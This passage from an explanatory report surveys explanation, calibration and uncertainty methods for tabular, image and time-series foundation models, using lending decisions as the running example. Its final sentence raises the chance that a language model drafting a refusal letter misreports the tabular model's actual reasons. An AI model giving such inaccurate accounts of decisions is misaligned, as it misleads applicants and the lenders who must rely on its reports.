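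A lender that saves the state of each run can test a suspected error in the salary conversion. It can have the agent continue from that step many times with the wrong salary and many times with the correct one, then compare how often it refuses. If the refusals persist with the correct salary, the lender should also correct the next suspect step before ruling out the conversion.

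## The same methods on tables, images and time series

Some foundation models fill in a column of a table, label an image or forecast a series of numbers. Their output is as simple as a conventional classifier's, so they help to show which difficulties come from free text and which come from size and pretraining. If a difficulty also affects a foundation model that returns only "decline, 0.83", free text can't be its only cause.

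If a difficulty disappears with these models, it is less safe to infer why, because they differ from large language models in other ways too. Many are much smaller, have public weights and return the same output every time, and any of these differences could be the reason.

### Tables: the training data becomes part of the input

A tabular foundation model keeps its weights fixed, whereas a conventional classifier adjusts its weights to learn from the lender's past applications. TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, takes in the whole table of past applications and outcomes together with the new applications, and returns predictions for the new ones in a single pass. Its developers pretrained it on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026), so it learned a general way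 of getting from a table to predictions. *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to tables with more than about 10,000 rows. *TabICLv2* reports that such models have recently overtaken gradient-boosted trees, the previous leaders, on tabular benchmarks.

Because a tabular foundation model reads the lender's table as input, one can test the effect of removing a column by deleting it and running the model again, without retraining. Rows work the same way. Measuring how each of 700 past applications affected a new decision takes 700 extra passes, whereas doing the same for 700 of a language model's training examples would take 700 training runs. This method covers only the lender's own table, and the pretraining data remain as hard to trace as before.

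Christoph Molnar's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, published in Mindful Modeler, times two measures of a column's importance. Permutation importance shuffles the column's values and records how much accuracy drops. Leave-one-covariate-out removes the column, retrains the model and compares accuracy. Over 100 repeats with one column, the two methods took about the same time for TabICL. For a random forest, leave-one-covariate-out took ten times as long as permutation importance.

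The forest was still much faster overall, although tuning it would have taken extra time. Permutation importance for a table of 1,000 rows took TabICL 104 seconds on a laptop, because it required 26 times as many predictions as one ordinary evaluation. Each call to TabICL processes the training table again, so Molnar recommends putting the original and shuffled rows into one call.

Both measures take little compute, but they aren't interchangeable. Leave-one-covariate-out has the same weakness as Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, because the retrained model can use monthly repayments in place of total debt. Permutation importance keeps the original model, which is the one a lender has to describe in a refusal letter.

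Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of columns. Olsen and Christensen compute a version called conditional Shapley values, which uses

v(S) = E[f(x) | x_S = x*_S]

This is the average prediction of model f over cases that share the applicant's values, x*, in the columns S. Estimating it accurately used to require training a separate model for each subset of columns. Olsen and Christensen instead use TabPFN to predict f's output from only the columns in S, which works for any model f. With eight columns, this takes 254 reduced tables and no training.

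TabPFN was tested on simulated data with correct values that could be calculated. When the columns were strongly correlated, only methods that assumed the right kind of distribution were more accurate. TabPFN did best in most cases across the simulated and real datasets. When tree-based methods did better, they did so only slightly and took far longer.

Conditional values can be the wrong thing to report even when they are accurate. Suppose a classifier's score equals standardized debt, which has a correlation of 0.9 with repayments. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the conditional values are 0.55 for debt and 0.45 for repayments (if the relationship is linear), although the classifier does not use repayments. A lender that must name the factors it considered should therefore not list repayments.

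Another option is to build the explanation into the model. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, which computes its raw score for each label as a base value plus one contribution per column. During pretraining, an extra loss penalizes contributions that don't match the model's output when it sees only some of the real values. On 14 datasets with few columns, the contributions closely matched those from KernelSHAP, a standard approximation of Shapley values (R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Computing them took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

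Without the extra loss, the same architecture had an R² of only 0.18, even though its contributions still added up exactly to the score. Satisfying the efficiency axiom was not enough to make them informative. ShapPFN's average AUROC was 0.848, against 0.851 for a random forest and 0.872 for TabPFN. On a credit dataset with 1,000 rows, the forest led with 0.851, followed by ShapPFN with 0.822 and TabPFN with 0.810. One dataset isn't enough to show which kind of model suits lending, but a lender can't assume that the foundation model will be more accurate.

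Tabular models also have a problem similar to a language model's sensitivity to wording. Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) point out in *EquiTabPFN* that models such as TabPFN can change their predictions when the possible outcomes are reordered. Coding "decline" as 0 and "approve" as 1, or the reverse, could therefore affect an applicant's score. By default, TabPFN averages eight passes over slightly altered inputs, which should reduce such effects. Disagreement between the passes shows how much the presentation matters, but it can't reveal what the model failed to learn in pretraining, because all eight use the same weights.

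### Images: underconfident models and shared encoders

The image classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested in 2017 were badly overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on familiar kinds of photos from ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.094. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time, with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt was then better calibrated as well as more accurate.

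On blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted photos, the older models' calibration error rose as the corruption got worse, but the newer models' error fell. The newer models were underconfident at first, and their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which cancelled out some of that underconfidence.

This can make temperature scaling harmful. Suppose a model with two labels has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9 on ordinary photos. Dividing its raw scores by 0.63 raises its confidence to the correct 0.9. If its confidence and accuracy on blurred photos are both 0.75, the same division raises its confidence to 0.85, which is too high. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

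These results do not show that pretraining makes models underconfident. The older Vision Transformer had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and the newer models differ from it in architecture and training methods as well. Hekler and colleagues did not separate these causes. The pattern was different again on four collections of medical images, where the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt were better calibrated than the two transformers, regardless of which model was newer.

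It is unclear whether models pretrained only on ImageNet are foundation models, and *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out for this reason. Of the 122 studies it covers, only 20 concern post-hoc methods, while 76 concern models designed to be explainable from the start.

A clearer case is SAM2, a foundation model for segmentation, the task of marking out the objects in an image. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, combined its encoder with a new decoder that labels every pixel, and trained the result on street scenes. They compared the plain model with four ways of estimating uncertainty:

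- Test-time augmentation averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of the image.
- Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs with random neurons switched off.
- A sub-ensemble uses ten decoders that share one encoder.
- Evidential learning trains the network to output a distribution over the class probabilities in one run.

In the table, accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The fourth column shows how often a wrongly labelled pixel had higher uncertainty than the median pixel in its image.

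| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong pixels above median uncertainty | Time per image | Calibration error in rain | Calibration error in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 76.6% | 1.0% | 76% | 59 ms | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.8% | 81% | 203 ms | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1% | 1.3% | 80% | 656 ms | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4% | 0.7% | 92% | 315 ms | 7.1% | 4.8% |
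| Evidential learning | 70.8% | 5.0% | 51% | 73 ms | 12.2% | 14.3% |

Evidential learning's 51% is no better than chance, because half of all pixels are above the median by definition. The sub-ensemble was best at picking out errors on clear images, but it was less well calibrated than the plain model in both rain and fog. Its decoders share one encoder, so they may all have made the same errors, as adapters that share pretrained weights can. The study doesn't test this explanation.

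No method was best in every condition. The plain model's calibration error was 1% on streets but 16.8% on indoor scenes, which had just 795 training images. Test-time augmentation reduced the indoor error to 3.0%, and it is the only one of the four methods that works without changing or retraining the model. Landgraf and colleagues did not apply the same methods to a conventional segmentation model, so we can't tell from their results whether the foundation encoder made uncertainty harder to estimate.

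### Time series: good calibration until forecasts feed on forecasts

A forecasting foundation model learns from many time series and then predicts new ones without further training. A lender might use one to forecast next month's repayments. Most of these models output quantiles, such as a value that repayments should stay below with 90% probability.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the calibration of five such models on six datasets, including heart rates, product reviews and crime reports. For quantiles q from 0.1 to 0.9, their measure is

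error = (1/9) · Σ |q − share of outcomes at or below the forecast for q|

The foundation models' errors were generally close to 0.05 or lower, except on patent data, where every model did badly. They were better calibrated than two conventional models fitted to each dataset, ARIMA (a classical statistical model) and N-BEATS (a neural network), which were both consistently underconfident.

The probable reason is the training loss. If y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast for quantile q, the loss is q(y − ŷ) when y is above ŷ and (1 − q)(ŷ − y) when it is below. Its average is lowest when a share q of outcomes falls below the forecast, so training rewards calibration directly. Adler and colleagues contrast this with the losses used for text and image models. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the usual classification loss is also proper (lowest on average when the predicted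 probabilities are the true ones), and pretrained language models can be well calibrated.

The advantage shrinks when a model has to forecast further ahead than it can in one pass. It then adds its own forecasts to the input and continues, as a language model does with its tokens. Suppose a balance changes each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1,000. After ten days, the standard deviation of the total change is about $3,160. A model that treats its ninth forecast as an observed value will give an interval for the tenth day wide enough for only one day's change. Its 80% interval would contain the outcome only 31% of the time.

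Adler and colleagues found that every model they ran by feeding its forecasts back in as input was overconfident on long forecasts. Sampling many possible futures and continuing each one separately worked better than continuing from a few fixed quantiles, but took more computation. Two models that could forecast the whole period without using their own output tended to be better calibrated still. Overconfidence from feeding a model its own output is therefore not specific to text.

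Explaining a forecast is easier than explaining a letter, because many forecasting models accept incomplete input. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute Shapley values for forecasts of electricity demand in south-west Germany. It divides the input into seven groups: temperature, sunshine, holidays and four periods of past demand. Seven groups have 128 subsets, so exact values take at most 128 runs per forecast. Groups are withheld by removing them or marking them as missing, which avoids having to invent replacement values. Only when all seven are withheld does the method use average past demand instead of a model output.

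Hertel and colleagues report that the explanations agree with what experts know about demand, which is evidence that they are plausible. The better reason to trust the scores is that they come from rerunning the actual model on inputs it can handle.

*On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting* (Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2025) applied more conventional explanation methods to both traditional forecasters and foundation models. It compared ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees with Chronos, which has 48 million parameters, and with a Llama language model fine-tuned to continue series of numbers. The table shows each model's error relative to that of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values, and lower is better.

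| Data | ARIMA | Boosted trees | Chronos | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 7.69 | 4.32 | 5.48 | 8.92 |
| Power use | 2.89 | 0.84 | 2.33 | 14.07 |
| Pedestrian counts | 1.86 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.77 |

The trees won all three comparisons, helped by features that the researchers had designed for each subject, such as moving averages. The share-price comparison used only six series, with widely varying errors, and Chronos did better than the trees on them when the researchers measured percentage error. Newer forecasting models may do better than this version of Chronos.

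Computing Shapley values for the trees was straightforward. For Chronos, the researchers trained a second set of trees to imitate its forecasts and explained those trees instead. They concluded that Chronos falls back on simple averages when patterns are complex. But the second set of trees may rely on averages because it can't reproduce what Chronos does. RoPE-LIME has the same weakness. Hertel and colleagues avoid it by running the foundation model itself.

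Widener and colleagues also used a version of LIME that replaces segments of a series. ARIMA's share-price forecasts depended mostly on the latest segment, while the scores for Chronos were spread more evenly across segments. This comparison is unreliable because they used the local average as the replacement for ARIMA and zeros for Chronos. Inserting the average barely changes a share-price series, but a run of zeros looks like a crash, so even old segments could seem important.

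Pretraining also makes it hard to find fair test data. Chronos's developers had already used the pedestrian data in its training and evaluation. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count by Meyer and colleagues in which only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 forecasting models were absent from every model's pretraining data. This overlap also affects calibration and conformal prediction, since a model may look better calibrated on cases it has already seen than it will be on new ones. Tabular models that learned only from synthetic tables avoid this problem.

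### Which difficulties remain when the output is simple

| Difficulty | Does it persist? |
|---|---|
| Turning the output into a number | Mostly not, though one must still choose which pixel or time step to explain |
| Deciding which outputs mean the same | No |
| Outputs that vary between runs | Not for most of these models, but it returns when forecasters sample possible futures |
| Removing input without making it unnatural | Much less when the model accepts missing columns or values |
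| The cost of rerunning the model | Yes, though scoring a few groups keeps it manageable |
| Tracing outputs to training data | Not for the user's own table, but yes for pretraining data |
| Calibration on unfamiliar data | Yes, and a correction fitted to familiar data can make it worse |
| Uncertainty hidden by shared pretrained weights | Probably, though the image results are only suggestive |
| Overconfidence when output becomes input | Yes |
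| Finding test cases the model hasn't seen | Yes, unless pretraining used only synthetic data |

A lender whose applications already consist of 12 numbers can avoid the first three difficulties by leaving the decision to a tabular model and using a language model only to write the letter. The lender would still have to check the letter against the tabular model's reasons, because the language model could misreport them.
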